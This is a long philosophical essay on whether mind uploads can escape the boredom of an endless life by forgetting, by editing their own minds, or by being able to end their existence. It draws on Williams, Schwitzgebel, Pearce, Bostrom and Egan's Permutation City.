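In *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel revises an idea he first published in 2014, that a bad memory would cure an immortal's boredom. His example comes from a Neil Gaiman story about ornamental carp that supposedly forget everything within thirty seconds. Their small pool always surprises them, and they greet old acquaintances as strangers. They can therefore repeat even pleasures that seem unrepeatable, such as meeting someone for the first time.

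Schwitzgebel argues that a person who wishes for immortality is probably wishing for a life of forgetting and repetition, though she might protest that she had something else in mind. If she imagined living on as a human being, she imagined having a finite brain, which would eventually forget almost everything. A larger finite mind would take longer to forget as much. He finds an infinite memory harder to imagine, because its owner would need a way to search it and to tell each memory from infinitely many others just like it.

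In *The Immortal's Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that nobody can escape the goldfish pool of repeated experience and remain recognisably human. He generously allows an immortal 100 trillion neurons, each with 100 trillion distinguishable states, and counts a difference in even one neuron during a ten-second period as a new experience. The number of possible human experiences is still finite, at about 1 followed by 1.4 quadrillion zeros. After having them all, an immortal would have to repeat them or move on to experiences that no human could have, and then to stranger ones without end. Eventually, the person who had wanted to live for ever would have no more reason to care about the resulting being than about a stranger.

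One of his readers objected that meaningful novelty would run out much earlier, because someone who had seen every possible picture at one resolution would learn little from sharper versions. This seems right, and it means the immortal would face the choice between repetition and strangeness sooner.

Schwitzgebel then imagines that his creator stops him mid-swim and asks what size of pool he would like. A small pool would contain only the best experiences, and a large one would offer more variety. He wouldn't be bored in either, because he would experience every circuit as new. He would choose a moderately large loop, with strange adventures and a long memory, but he finds the value of repetition hard to judge.

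Williams's idea of a categorical desire provides one way to choose the pool's length. A person who wants to stay alive to bring up a child needs a pool at least twenty years long, and a historian may need forty years to finish her book. An hour-long loop of pure bliss would be too short for either.

### Fading memories and returning desires

In *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, Bruckner (2012) replies to Williams by appealing to three human traits, each of which could make up for a shortfall in the one before. The first is that memories decay, so people could again enjoy and be motivated by things they had done long ago and forgotten. The second is that desires often return some time after they are satisfied, even if people remember satisfying them. A man who sold his boat at forty after years of sailing may want another at seventy. The third is ingenuity. If too many old desires were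 still dormant, people would keep inventing new pastimes, careers and ways of life.

The first two traits challenge Williams's premise that once a pursuit stops engaging a person, it never engages her again. If they work, an immortal would not need endless variety. Suppose an upload has sixty pursuits and each holds her interest for twenty years. She would return to each after 1,180 years, and if her memory lasts 1,000 years, she would return as a beginner. She could also keep much the same character, since she would always be choosing from the same sixty pursuits. According to the IEET essay, Bruckner has categorical desires in mind, so the upload would recover things to live for as well as things to enjoy.

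Bruckner also defends his proposal against the objections that a person could not keep one character through so much variety, or remain the same person after so much forgetting. *Forgetting in Immortality*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, responds to both objections by distinguishing essential memories from inessential ones. An immortal who lost only inessential memories could enjoy experiences that had grown stale without losing her connection to her past self. This works as long as her essential memories take up limited space, which would require her to be strict about what counted as essential.

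In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman accepts that returning to forgotten projects might prevent boredom for people with the right traits. But a mortal can't find out whether forgetting gardening for a thousand years would make her love it again. An upload might be able to test this by having its memories of gardening removed, though it would have to trust that the removal did no other damage.

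### What forgetting costs

The psychologist Shimon Edelman (2018) concludes in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness* that a very long-lived person can have at most two of three things: an identity built from all her memories, the joy of new experiences, and the long life itself. Joy requires novelty, and after a day's walk through a canyon in Utah, Edelman wondered whether he could still feel that thrill if he repeated the walk the next day. But new experiences take up memory, which is finite. She must therefore discard experiences that helped make her who she is, or settle for an existence that might be contented but would contain little joy.

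Edelman doesn't think extra memory would solve the problem, because enough new memories would transform a person, as deleting old ones would. He cites as evidence a study in which twenty people with exceptional memories for their own lives scored higher than other people on a questionnaire about openness to absorbing and "self-altering" experiences. This correlation between a good memory and a personality trait does not show that accumulating memories changes anyone's identity.

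Edelman also distinguishes normal forgetting, which he thinks leaves identity intact, from the forcible deletion of memories that are central to a person's emotional life. This distinction weakens his argument, because if memories lose half their detail every century, normal forgetting alone keeps them within a fixed capacity and nobody has to delete any by force. Edelman could reply that a year reduced to a single bit is no longer a memory. But someone with ordinary human expectations might not mind, and Edelman accepts that the problem disappears for people who are content with a fluid identity.

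Some things people value seem to depend on remembering. A marriage is hardly a marriage if the spouses forget each other, and a mathematician whose memory lasts 500 years cannot finish a proof that takes 600. The usual reply is that a person could keep the commitment and forget the details, as long-married couples already do. This works well for commitments that don't require progress toward a goal, such as being kind to strangers. The mathematician could rely on good notes, but notes would help the couple much less. Edelman doubts that an external record of personal experience could feel like remembering, and a husband who learned from a file that he had been married for six centuries might feel that he was reading about somebody else.

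Forgetting might also prevent growth, since an upload that forgot every quarrel might never learn patience. However, forgetting an experience need not undo its effects. Most adults can read without remembering how they learned, and a patient person may have forgotten what made her patient. But weariness might persist in the same way. Elina could forget all her lovers and still be cold towards the next, because her coldness had become part of her character. This is a serious problem for the proposal to cure boredom by forgetting, which assumes that boredom is stored with the memories that caused it.

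Another complaint is that a life of forgetting and starting again has no shape. It may contain thousands of good stories, but they don't form a single story. A larger pool would help, since each circuit could then have a beginning, a development and an end. People also already forget most of their lives and make sense of them from what they remember. These replies should satisfy somebody who cares about how her life seems to her at each stage, but not Beglin's immortal, who wants her life as a whole to stand for something.

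Removing one memory without harming others is also hard in practice. Suppose a woman met her husband at a concert where a violinist played Bach's second partita, and she now asks her host to delete the piece from her memory so that she can hear it afresh. Her memory of the evening will have a gap, and if the music is what usually reminds her of the evening, she may lose the rest of that memory too. Erasing one recording of the concert would not be enough, because traces of the partita could be anywhere in her mind. Edelman describes people as repeatedly going over some memories, distilling others into concepts and stories, and distorting many to fit what they already believe.

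The mind can cope with such connections when it forgets naturally, because details go slowly enough for it to adjust. The host could also avoid the problem by restoring the woman from an old backup. She would be coherent, since she had once been in exactly that state, but she would lose all her memories since then. If the backup dated from before the concert, she would not recognise her husband.

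### The thousandth identical century

Suppose a host restores an upload and its entire world to the same saved state every hundred years, and nothing from outside ever reaches them. If the machine is deterministic, every century will be exactly the same. If the first was worth living, are the others worth anything?

In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel asks this about a whole universe that repeats itself, and describes four possible answers. If a single run has the value x, they are:

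| View | Value of two runs | Value of endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Value | x | x |
| Linear Value | 2x | infinite |
| Diminishing Returns | between x and 2x | finite or infinite |
| Loss of Value | less than x | worse, perhaps infinitely bad |

The last two views draw on the idea that rarity matters. One *Mona Lisa* is precious, but if there were a billion, none would be worth much. Schwitzgebel suspects this may only reflect a habit of valuing things by market price. He returns to the goldfish to argue against Equal Value and Loss of Value, this time making each circuit identical in every detail. He thinks that if someone stopped the fish and explained this, it would still want to see what was round the next bend. Stopping it would deprive it of good experiences, however often it had already had them. He allows that the first circuit may be special, and settles on Diminishing Returns.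 If each run were worth half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2x, but if the value of a run never fell below a tenth of x, the total would grow without limit.

Pain provides a stronger argument against Equal Value than the happy fish does. If repetition added nothing, tormenting an upload for a thousand identical centuries would be no worse than tormenting it for one. That is very hard to believe, since each century would hurt as much as the first. Equal Value also makes tiny differences implausibly important. If one leaf fell differently in the second century, that century would no longer be an exact repeat and might count in full, even though nobody in the simulation noticed.

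A repeated century may still be worth less than an ordinary one. Schwitzgebel wrote a story in which a man uploads himself into a tiny world and relives the same moment of dancing, with small variations, for a billion subjective years. In an exchange with him about *The Immortal's Dilemma*, a reader suspected that most of the value of a great dance move comes from remembering it and from other people's appreciation, so the man's dancing might be worth no more than a dog's stretching. Schwitzgebel also mentions an acquaintance whose mother had severe amnesia. The mother begged to visit Las Vegas and complained that she never got to go any more. Her son took her, and on the day they returned she was begging to go again, with the same complaint.

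She may have enjoyed every minute of the trip, which would have been good for her, but she never had the satisfaction of having gone. Edelman goes further and doubts that he could credibly claim to have been happy if he soon forgot an experience entirely. That seems too strong, because a pleasure is pleasant while it lasts. But memory adds something to most pleasures, and a person who keeps starting again would go without it each time.

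The thousandth century can therefore be worth something to the upload living through it, even if it gives no one a reason to want it in advance. If a historian wants her book to exist, she will achieve that in the first century, and writing it again in the next 999 will add nothing. If she wants the pleasure of writing, she will get it in every century. Exact repetition is better at prolonging pleasures than at serving the projects people usually want to survive for.

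### Fading, scheduled erasure and erasure by the host

An upload might lose its memories because they fade naturally, because it scheduled their erasure, or because its host removed them. Any of these could make old pleasures fresh again, but could also make it harder to tell whether the upload had suffered.

Forgetting pain does not undo it. If a drug erased a patient's memory of an operation without dulling the pain, the operation would still have hurt. The same is true of boredom. Suppose an upload schedules a memory erasure every 500 years, but is bored for the last 200 years of each cycle. Over 100,000 years it would be bored for 40,000, yet it would never remember more than 200 of them. In the first 300 years of a cycle, it would remember none and might sincerely recommend the arrangement. If it scheduled the erasures every 300 years instead, it would avoid the boredom altogether. Scheduled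 erasure can therefore prevent suffering or hide it, depending on whether it comes before the suffering or after.

The upload would have to learn the right interval from experience, and erasure destroys that experience, though it could leave its later selves a note about when the boredom began. The person due for a scheduled erasure may also no longer want it. Someone who agreed to it 500 years ago may since have fallen in love. Asking for her consent again on the day would protect her, but it would also let her keep the memories that were starting to bore her. A total erasure that also removed her character would bring her close to Williams's series of separate lives, in which she could not judge the next life as something for her.

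The natural fading of memory hides less unhappiness. A woman who was miserable last year still remembers it this year and can try to change whatever made her miserable. But she forgets the distant past, so she might not notice a slow decline. If she enjoyed life slightly less each century, she could not compare how she felt now with how she had felt 5,000 years earlier.

Erasure by the host is the most dangerous kind of forgetting, because the host may benefit from concealing suffering. It might erase the last hour of a resident's memory whenever she asked to leave. She would eventually ask again, each time thinking it was her first request. If a visitor asked the residents whether they had ever wanted to leave, they would all honestly say no. The visitor could discover the truth only from a record that the host could not alter.

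## Altering the mind so that it does not tire

An upload whose weariness had become part of its character would have to change that character, because forgetting would not help. It could try removing the feeling of boredom, raising its usual mood, giving itself new desires or enlarging its abilities.

### What each edit puts at risk

Some of these edits threaten Williams's identity condition, and others his desirability condition. An upload could lose its identity more easily than someone with a body. On the physical reading of Williams, a man whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same man, because he has the same body. An upload has kept only the pattern of its memories, thoughts and character. If keeping that pattern was enough for the person to survive uploading, they may not survive losing most of it.

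Suppose the pianist who has been bored by everything for thirty years deletes only the feeling of boredom. She keeps her memories and tastes, so she still meets the identity condition. But she wanted to survive in order to play, and she still doesn't care whether she plays. The edit makes her more comfortable but doesn't meet the desirability condition.

A modest rise in her usual mood would threaten neither condition, and might give her back the energy to pursue her old aims. The danger is a mood that no longer responds to events. If she felt equally delighted after a superb concert and after one she had ruined, her feelings would no longer guide her towards playing well. That would threaten the desirability condition, because she wanted to survive in order to play well.

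New desires would give her something to live for, but perhaps nothing she cares about now. Her present self can see the appeal of installing a love of the cello, but if she installs a passion for collecting bus tickets, her future will be full of satisfactions that mean nothing to her now, and the desirability condition fails. Replacing most of her desires at once would also violate the identity condition, at least on Mitchell-Yellin's stricter reading.

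Enlarged abilities could make her old pursuits so easy that she no longer enjoyed them, which again threatens the desirability condition. If the enlargement went far enough, she might become one of Schwitzgebel's strange successors, and the identity condition would be in doubt too. She might not become useful in Bostrom's solved world either. According to Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, machines there would be better than people even at enriching people's own lives. Vanderbeke (2024), in *The Digital Hereafter*, expects later uploads to process information better than earlier ones, and the widening gap to produce hierarchies. If so, an early upload might have to enlarge its mind anyway, just to keep up with later ones.

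### Making boredom impossible

The philosopher David Pearce wants to remove boredom and raise everyone's mood. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto on his website HedWeb, he proposes to abolish suffering by redesigning the biology that produces it. He predicts that boredom will become "neurophysiologically impossible" within a few generations. He had drugs and genes in mind, but an upload could seek the same result by editing its program.

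Pearce argues that natural selection preserved the capacity for boredom because being bored in some conditions was useful. The feeling depends on feedback mechanisms that make the brain respond less to a repeated stimulus, either quickly, through habituation, or more slowly, as genes adjust the brain's receptors. He thinks engineers could replace these mechanisms. As evidence he cites laboratory experiments in which electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres stays pleasant however long it lasts. He also cites déjà vu, in which something new feels familiar, and its rarer opposite, jamais vu, in which something familiar feels new. If the sense of novelty does not depend on real novelty, every second of a life could feel like a revelation.

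Williams had already argued that if boredom is a kind of perception, removing it only makes people less aware of their circumstances. Pearce's own example, jamais vu, partly supports Williams because the feeling is mistaken, as it would be for a woman who felt every morning that she had never seen her kitchen before.

But she would not have to believe the feeling. She could enjoy the freshness while remembering that she had seen the kitchen 10,000 times. An upload that could not feel bored could still ask a friend whether it seemed to care about anything. Removing boredom reduces a person's awareness only if she has no other way to learn what boredom would have shown her. And if an edit makes the pianist love music again, her relation to her surroundings has improved, so there is no poverty left for her to perceive. Williams's answer is therefore strong against an upload that only silences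 its boredom, but much weaker against one that recovers its interests.

According to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, Pearce wants "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, in which people would always feel good, but better or worse as their circumstances changed. If the pianist's moods now range from −10 to 10, an edit might move them to between 70 and 90. A concert at 90 would still attract her more than scales at 70, so she would have a reason to stop practising scales. She would keep the information that boredom provides without the unpleasantness. Pearce gives practical reasons for preferring this to uniform pleasure, which would leave people unable to look after themselves or plan the relief of suffering elsewhere. An upload in that condition would also leave every decision about its backups to its host.

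A gradient of well-being may guide people less firmly than pain does. Someone at 70 has less reason to hurry than someone at −10, and might practise scales for another century before giving a concert.

*The End of Suffering*, in Philosophy Now, reports a British poll for a BBC television series in which 72% said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. They may have doubted that such a drug could exist, or wanted their happiness to have some other cause.

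An upload could also keep boredom and change what provokes it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that people should not tire of very general things, such as caring about other minds, or of very basic ones, such as breathing. Between these extremes, he thinks they should seek novelty, which he roughly defines as something with more to learn from it. An upload edited this way would never tire of its friends' company as such, but it would tire of hearing them tell the same story. This is a better goal than abolishing boredom, although Yudkowsky admits that human boredom probably doesn't work this way now.

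Thompson replied to Williams in 2018 that our disposition to boredom is contingent. This may be little comfort to people with bodies, who have the disposition even if they might have lacked it. An upload might be able to remove it. Williams could respond that he was writing about human lives, and that someone who cannot be bored no longer has a human character. That would rescue the boredom thesis, but it would give an upload no reason to keep the disposition unless it valued being human in that respect.

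Gorman thinks that nobody has good reason to bet on having the right psychology for immortality. An upload that could install the right psychology would instead be betting that the edit would work. It could test the edit for a century, though a century without boredom is weak evidence about the next million years.

### Peer and the table legs

In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) imagines an upload who modifies his own mind to stay satisfied. Peer, once a man named David Hawthorne, lives with his partner Kate as a stowaway in the software of a virtual city. A program called an exoself edits his mind on his instructions. In one chapter he is working at a lathe beside a warehouse that holds the 162,329 table legs he has made. At nine a day, that would have taken him almost fifty years. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

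Yudkowsky quotes this scene in *Complex Novelty*. Making table legs is only one of Peer's vocations, because the exoself gives him a new one at random every few decades. Before carpentry he studied higher mathematics and proved several important results in group theory. Before that he wrote more than 300 comic operas and staged most of them for puppets, and before that he spent 67 years studying the brain. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

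Kate calls these "prosthetic interests". She thinks Peer should be more selective, let himself get bored with things, and return to them later if he feels like it. He replies that her way of living includes decades of aimless depression, which she could edit away, so her dissatisfaction is as deliberate as his contentment. This is hard to answer, because once an upload can edit its own mind at will, leaving it alone is also a decision. But Kate can still learn something about what she is doing from her moods. Peer would be just as happy carving spoons, so his happiness is no evidence that table legs are worth making.

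Unlike the oboe for Gorman's bored immortal, Peer's vocations do not feel alien to him, because the exoself makes him love each one for its own sake. Anyone who objects to them has to do so from the standpoint of an earlier Peer, or of Hawthorne, who had no reason to look forward to a warehouse of table legs.

Thompson's other reply to Williams is that a person's central desires can last while others come and go. Peer has tried something like this by making his interest in Kate one of the few things the exoself may not change. The result is discouraging because it shows that a desire can survive for centuries without much influence on how someone lives. Peer has not met Kate for almost ten years, and when she sends an urgent message he is reluctant to leave his timber.

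Thompson's reply works better if the lasting desire gives rise to the passing ones. A woman who always wants to relieve pain might train as a nurse, then run a hospital, then spend a century studying anaesthetics. She would have both a settled character and new things to do, so she would avoid Williams's choice between sameness and becoming someone else. Williams would ask why the lasting desire should not wear out as well. An upload could lock it, but a locked desire can persist after the reasons for it are gone. If the woman had locked her love for her husband, she would go on loving him even if he became cruel.

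Peer thinks he can prove that his interests will never run out. In the worst case, he could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, the number two for the next hundred, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever the numbers became too big for it. Kate answers that he might as well be doing that already. His proof establishes an endless supply of topics, provided that his mind can keep growing, but he would have to edit his mind to find most of them interesting. Growth also causes problems, because when Peer adds neurons to his memory, recall slows down and he has to adjust the rest of his mind to match.

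Eventually the virtual city stops growing. Peer realises that the machine running him now has only a finite number of states, and concludes that he has become an "endless series of people", each happy for their own reasons and linked to the others by memory. He decides to give up that link and become a population all at once, to keep Kate company. She tells him this would simply mean dying. He replies that the new people will be happy, and that happiness is all that defines him now.

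Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, judges that Peer has crossed the line between transforming himself and dying, and has given up any illusion that Hawthorne is immortal. Farnell seems right about the final step. If being happy for one's own reasons were enough to make someone Peer, every contented person would be Peer. It is harder to say whether Hawthorne had already ceased to exist by the time Peer was writing operas.

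### Being bored and leading a boring life

Peer never feels bored at his lathe, but his life there may still be boring. Bostrom draws this distinction in *Deep Utopia*. Boredom is a feeling that sufficiently advanced technology could prevent, but whether a life is boring depends on what it contains, and the person living it may be wrong about that. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the inhabitants of Bostrom's utopia could also give themselves an overwhelming sense that their lives were meaningful. These feelings might still be mistaken.

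Bostrom suggests that lovers of art who ran out of works to appreciate could refine their standards of interest to notice finer differences. This would keep them interested. But if someone can make a painting interesting by changing the viewer, its interest is hardly objective, so the proposal answers the problem of feeling bored better than the problem of leading a boring life. His example of tea is more convincing, because the value of tea doesn't depend on its being interesting. Many years of study might exhaust what a person can get from Shakespeare, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, might be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

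A contented but monotonous life is bad for the person living it only if something besides feelings can make a life go badly, which hedonists deny. Dietz (2021) defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for someone in itself and only displeasure is bad. On this view, Peer's decades at the lathe were as good for him as equally pleasant decades of composing. *Hedonism* (2015) notes that some people have found the view crude, and that critics have long called it a philosophy fit for swine because it seems to recommend the life of a happy pig.

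Hedonists can reply that people who pity Peer are imagining how bored they would be in his workshop. That is a good reply, because it is very difficult to imagine enjoying the hundred-thousandth table leg. But hedonists who simply add up pleasure also have to accept some surprising conclusions. If a year of mild contentment counts as 1 and a year of a superb life as 100, then 10,000 mildly contented years at the lathe (a total of 10,000) are better than eighty superb years (8,000).

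Objectivists hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring. On this view, Peer's theorems may have enriched his life even though no other mathematician will read them. His table legs add much less to it, since he has no use for them. But objectivists need not think that monotony is bad in itself. A nurse who made the same rounds for 10,000 years, and relieved pain on each of them, would have a monotonous life with a great deal of good in it. On this account, monotony harms a person when it crowds out better things, and Peer's neglect of Kate is a more serious loss than the sameness of his work.

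Both sides can agree that Peer is not suffering and needs no rescue. Someone deciding whether to become like him must also ask whether his life would serve her aims. It would if she wants only to feel good, but a historian with a book to finish has very little reason to choose it, even if hedonism is the correct theory of what is good for her. Settling the dispute about well-being would therefore not settle whether his life meets the desirability condition.

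Chastain argued in 2021 that a life can be desirable without categorical desire. If so, someone who has lost all her categorical desires may still have a reason to go on. A man might have no project he would stay alive for and still enjoy each day. If his host asked whether he would like another year, he could sensibly say yes because he expects to enjoy it.

If Chastain is right that enjoyment is enough, editing is also less dangerous, because an upload could leave its desires alone and make a small adjustment to its mood. If it needed something to live for, it might have to install new desires, which would put its character at risk.

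### Twenty small edits

An upload who makes only small edits to her mind might still end up with an unrecognisable character. Suppose a historian's concern for history stands at 100 points on some scale. She has begun to find her work slightly tiresome, and she enjoys puzzles. At the end of each century she may transfer 5 points of concern from history to puzzles. She agrees to the first transfer because the person she becomes will still care about nearly all the same things. Her successor accepts the next one for the same reason.

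The first historian would reject any future self whose concern for history was more than 40 points below her own. She would therefore accept the first eight edits, which lower it to 60, and refuse the ninth. But the ninth edit is up to the version of her whose concern is already 60, and that version would accept a successor at 20. By the twentieth edit, after 2,000 years, the historian no longer cares about history at all, though every version approved of the next.

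concern for history after n edits = 100 − 5n

The historian gets different results from the desirability condition depending on whether she applies it to consecutive lives or to the first and last. Each life is adequately related to the aims of the person just before it, but the last life is not adequately related to those of the first person. Each version of her therefore has a reason to choose her next century, but together these choices lead to a life that the first person had good reason to avoid.

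A girl who grows up may also keep few of her early aims, but her interests change mainly because she learns about the world, and she can often explain what she learned. The historian's interest in history fell because she edited her mind to reduce it. A girl's character also usually steadies with age, whereas an upload can keep making edits of the same size forever. If the historian also edited her standards for approving edits, her later versions' approval would mean very little.

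Edits without a fixed direction would move her away from her starting point more slowly. If each edit were as likely to add 5 points as to remove them, her typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of edits. Moving 40 points would then take about 64 edits instead of eight, or 6,400 years at one edit a century. This would easily protect her over a life of a thousand years, but in an endless life it would only delay the problem.

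The historian could protect herself better by comparing every proposed edit with her first self. A written rule would stop her at 60 points. She could also keep a copy of her first self and run it whenever she needed its opinion. But the copy would be a person too, woken every century to judge a stranger and then shut down again. The rule would also give an inexperienced upload a veto over someone who had lived for thousands of years. It seems wiser to fix a few central aims, as Thompson's reply suggests, and let the rest change.

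### Who may make the changes

In the cases discussed so far, uploads edit themselves, but the host could also edit them. Pearce doubts that anyone will force happiness on the unwilling, and asks what right a state would have to compel people to go on suffering. His question is a fair challenge to a host that forbids editing. If a change of settings would end an upload's misery and the host won't allow it, the host shares responsibility for that misery.

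However, Pearce overlooks people who would profit from making others content. Vanderbeke describes a story by Laxman Londhe in which someone preserves a brilliant scientist's brain against his will and makes it work on a unified theory of physics. The man in charge suggests stimulating the brain's pain or pleasure centres to overcome any resistance. Pleasure used this way would be as coercive as pain, and a host that needed labour would have the same motive to use it. An upload might also have no legal remedy. Vanderbeke notes that uploads in Egan's novel cannot take legal action and have to rely on supporters outside.

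An upload's consent to an edit of its mind counts most when given beforehand, because the edit itself may cause any later approval. But a general permission signed on the day of uploading should not cover whatever the host wants to change 4,000 years later. Someone whom boredom has made indifferent to everything may be unable to give a considered answer, so it would be sensible for uploads to name in advance a trusted friend who could refuse on their behalf.

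Another difficulty is that a mind might refuse an enlargement for which it would later be grateful. Bostrom illustrates this with a fable. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, a rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater, and his trustees spend the money giving it a mind, which eventually becomes superintelligent. A character wonders whether the trustees should have stopped if the heater had asked, early on, to remain a heater. A host could use later gratitude to justify almost any enlargement, so when an upload can understand the proposal and refuses it, the refusal should stand.

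An upload could reverse many edits by restoring its old settings, but only if it wanted to. Pearce writes that there can be no going back from the happiness he proposes, and that whoever chooses it also chooses a lifetime's "freedom from second thoughts". He means this as a recommendation, but an upload that could not have second thoughts could not discover that it had made a mistake. In HedWeb's *Objections* he takes seriously the worry that people might get stuck in a state better than the present one but far from the best. He replies that even this would be much better than what natural selection has given us. That may persuade someone in agony, but a slightly bored upload would have more to lose by getting stuck.

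In an extreme example from Egan, Peer escapes the pain of losing Kate, who he believes has left him, by putting himself into a fifteen-minute loop in which he climbs down an endless skyscraper. He remembers that she has gone, but it doesn't bother him. He has also hidden from himself whether he set the loop to stop. He consented to all of this, but inside the loop he has no wish to withdraw his consent.

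One safeguard would be to make each edit lapse after a year. The upload would return to its old settings for a day, keeping its memories of the year, and then decide whether to renew the edit. It would know both conditions, and the edit would not be distorting its judgement. Pearce expects that giving up such happiness would be unendurably traumatic. If he is right, the upload might renew the edit out of distress rather than approval, so its mood should probably be lowered slowly. He also says that this kind of dependence is a problem only if it harms someone or if the supply might fail. An upload's host would control the supply and could threaten to cut it off.

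A host that can stop residents from complaining can also hide their misery. If 40 of its 1,000 residents complained of boredom last year and none complain this year, the host may have improved the simulation or made those residents happier. It may also have left them as miserable as before and removed their inclination to mention it, or their wish to leave. Outsiders could not tell from the lack of complaints which of these had happened, and removing the inclination or the wish might be cheapest for the host.

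A doctor could look for signs of misery in an embodied person's face, sleep or appetite, but an upload's host controls the equivalents. At a meeting in Egan's novel, an upload called Durham hides his disappointment by disconnecting his simulated face from his simulated brain, and Peer notices only because he does it crudely. A host could do this to a resident with more skill. An inspector would then have to look for misery in the running program itself, which requires knowing which part of a brain's wiring does what, and nobody knows that yet. Disconnecting a face requires much less knowledge, so hosts could learn to hide misery long before inspectors could detect it.

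## The option to end one's existence

An upload whose tedium neither forgetting nor editing can relieve could still end its existence, if it has the means. Elina Makropulos had a similar option, since she could refuse the next dose of her elixir. It is therefore unclear whether Williams's argument counts against every endless life or only against one that the person cannot choose to end.

### Does an exit answer Williams?

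Some readers think Williams's argument counts only against compelled immortality. Pereira and Timmerman quote his remark about people being "lucky in having the chance to die", which supports this reading. An upload that can end its existence still has that chance. Beglin's worry in *Should I Choose to Never Die?* also depends on losing that chance, since he thinks eternal boredom is so bad partly because even the worst mortal lives end. On this reading, such an upload can live for as long as its life is good and then die, so it has nothing to fear from Williams's argument.

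The reading doesn't fit Williams's essay very well. Elina became bored while she was still free to end her life, and Williams concludes that nobody could have a reason to live a human life eternally, whether or not they could end it. Behrendt and several other readers take his main target to be long life itself. The option to end her existence limits how long a person has to put up with boredom, but it doesn't stop her from becoming bored.

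The option to end one's existence also doesn't make an endless life good, just as being free to walk out of a dull film doesn't make the film worth watching. If every upload eventually chooses to die, none will have found an endless life worth living, which is roughly what Williams predicted. The option therefore doesn't refute his conclusion about eternity, but it removes most of its practical importance.

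The American sitcom *The Good Place* suggests that an exit might do more than this. In its heaven, according to the Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre, endless pleasure has left the residents bored and unable to think clearly. The main characters install a door that anyone can walk through to end their existence, and Christianity Today reports that the residents cheer ecstatically at the idea. The Prindle Institute interprets the story to mean that the possibility of ending gives existence meaning. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, notes that the philosopher Todd May appears in the finale to support a similar claim about mortality.

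The cheers make sense if the residents felt oppressed by having no way out. A door would relieve that feeling at once, even for people who never used it, and would make staying a choice. But it would not restore the urgency that May finds in mortal lives, because someone who can leave at any time can also put off leaving indefinitely, so she still has no deadline for her novel. The door also wouldn't give a bored resident anything to do. The show's creator, Michael Schur, doesn't seem to expect it to relieve boredom. Den of Geek's *The Good Place Ending Explained* quotes him as saying that things get boring if they go on forever, however great they are, and three of his four human heroes eventually walk through the door.

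Thomas Nagel was more optimistic than Williams. According to the New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019), he wrote that if he had to choose between living another week and dying in five minutes, he would always choose the week, unless his death could prevent something even worse. He inferred that he would be glad to live forever, and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good* endorses this inference, calling the choice of an extra week every week "equivalent to choosing to live forever".

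If Nagel really did choose another week every time, he would live the same life as if he had chosen eternity once, but the two choices are very different. Someone who chooses weekly can consider how the last week went and decide to stop living, which someone who has chosen eternity cannot do. Nagel also uses what he wants now to predict what he would want after a million weeks.

Pereira and Timmerman consider a weaker version of Williams's view, on which someone who has lost her old categorical desires may reasonably end her life but need not. They object that she could then also reasonably prefer immortality, which Williams denied. The weaker view therefore fails as an interpretation of Williams, but it describes quite well what an option to end one's existence should offer. Nobody should tell an upload to end its existence if it has run out of projects but still enjoys its days.

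### What a real exit requires

An upload has a real exit only if it knows that it can end its existence, is able to want to, and can do so without the host's permission. The exit also fails if anyone later restarts a backup or copy of the upload.

During a very long life, an upload may forget that it has an exit. If it learns about the exit on arrival and keeps each memory for 1,000 years, it may forget long before it wants to stop existing, so somebody must keep reminding it. It also needs to know what the exit does. In *The Good Place*, nobody is certain what lies beyond the door, though according to Christianity Today a peaceful oblivion is most likely. An upload might sensibly avoid such a door if it suspected that the host was only moving people to a cheaper machine.

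The comedy series *Upload* shows how little control a resident of a digital afterlife may have. As Bhargava describes the series in *Upload*, Nathan's girlfriend Ingrid presses him to agree to uploading in a hospital emergency. She still owns his account and threatens to delete it when he doesn't do as she wishes. An employee of the company that runs his afterlife can put him to sleep by sliding a stylus. Staff can view, corrupt or delete his memories, and a supervisor can override a resident's privacy settings. A host with these powers could prevent a resident from ending his existence by putting him to sleep whenever he tried. Ingrid's power to delete Nathan doesn't give him that option either, because she decides when to use it. He needs protection from unwanted deletion as much as he needs the option to end his existence.

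An upload cannot act without its host, whose machine carries out every step of its thinking. It can therefore end its existence without permission only if the host has no power to refuse. An upload might send its request to an outside trustee with authority over the machines, or a law might require hosts to delete uploads that ask. Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, warn that digital immortality may replace death with a new dependency on corporate systems. That dependency would matter most when an upload wanted to end its existence.

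Some residents who ask for deletion may only want a different host. Nathan's mother takes him, stored on a hard disk, to look for a digital afterlife she can afford, so that Ingrid will no longer control him, but she finds none as good as the one he has. If moving were easy, an upload with a cruel host could leave without ceasing to exist, and a request for deletion would be better evidence that the upload was tired of life itself.

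The backups that protect an upload from accidents also make it harder to leave. Suppose it has 100 stored copies and each attempt to delete one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance that at least one copy survives is then about 9.5%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Anyone who found that copy could restart it, and it would wake with no memory of deciding to end its existence. If a host kept restoring it to a closed, deterministic world, it would end its existence at the same moment in every run, but never permanently.

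If two running copies of a woman have lived apart for a century and one of them wants to stop, the other should not be deleted too. Each copy therefore needs its own option to end its existence. A copy who takes that option can only ask that nobody start another copy of her.

An inspector could confirm that a host had deleted every copy it had declared, but not that it had declared them all. Encrypting the backups would not solve this problem, because a dishonest host could copy the upload while it was running. An upload that chooses to end its existence must therefore trust people it will never be able to check on.

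### A door nobody can want to use

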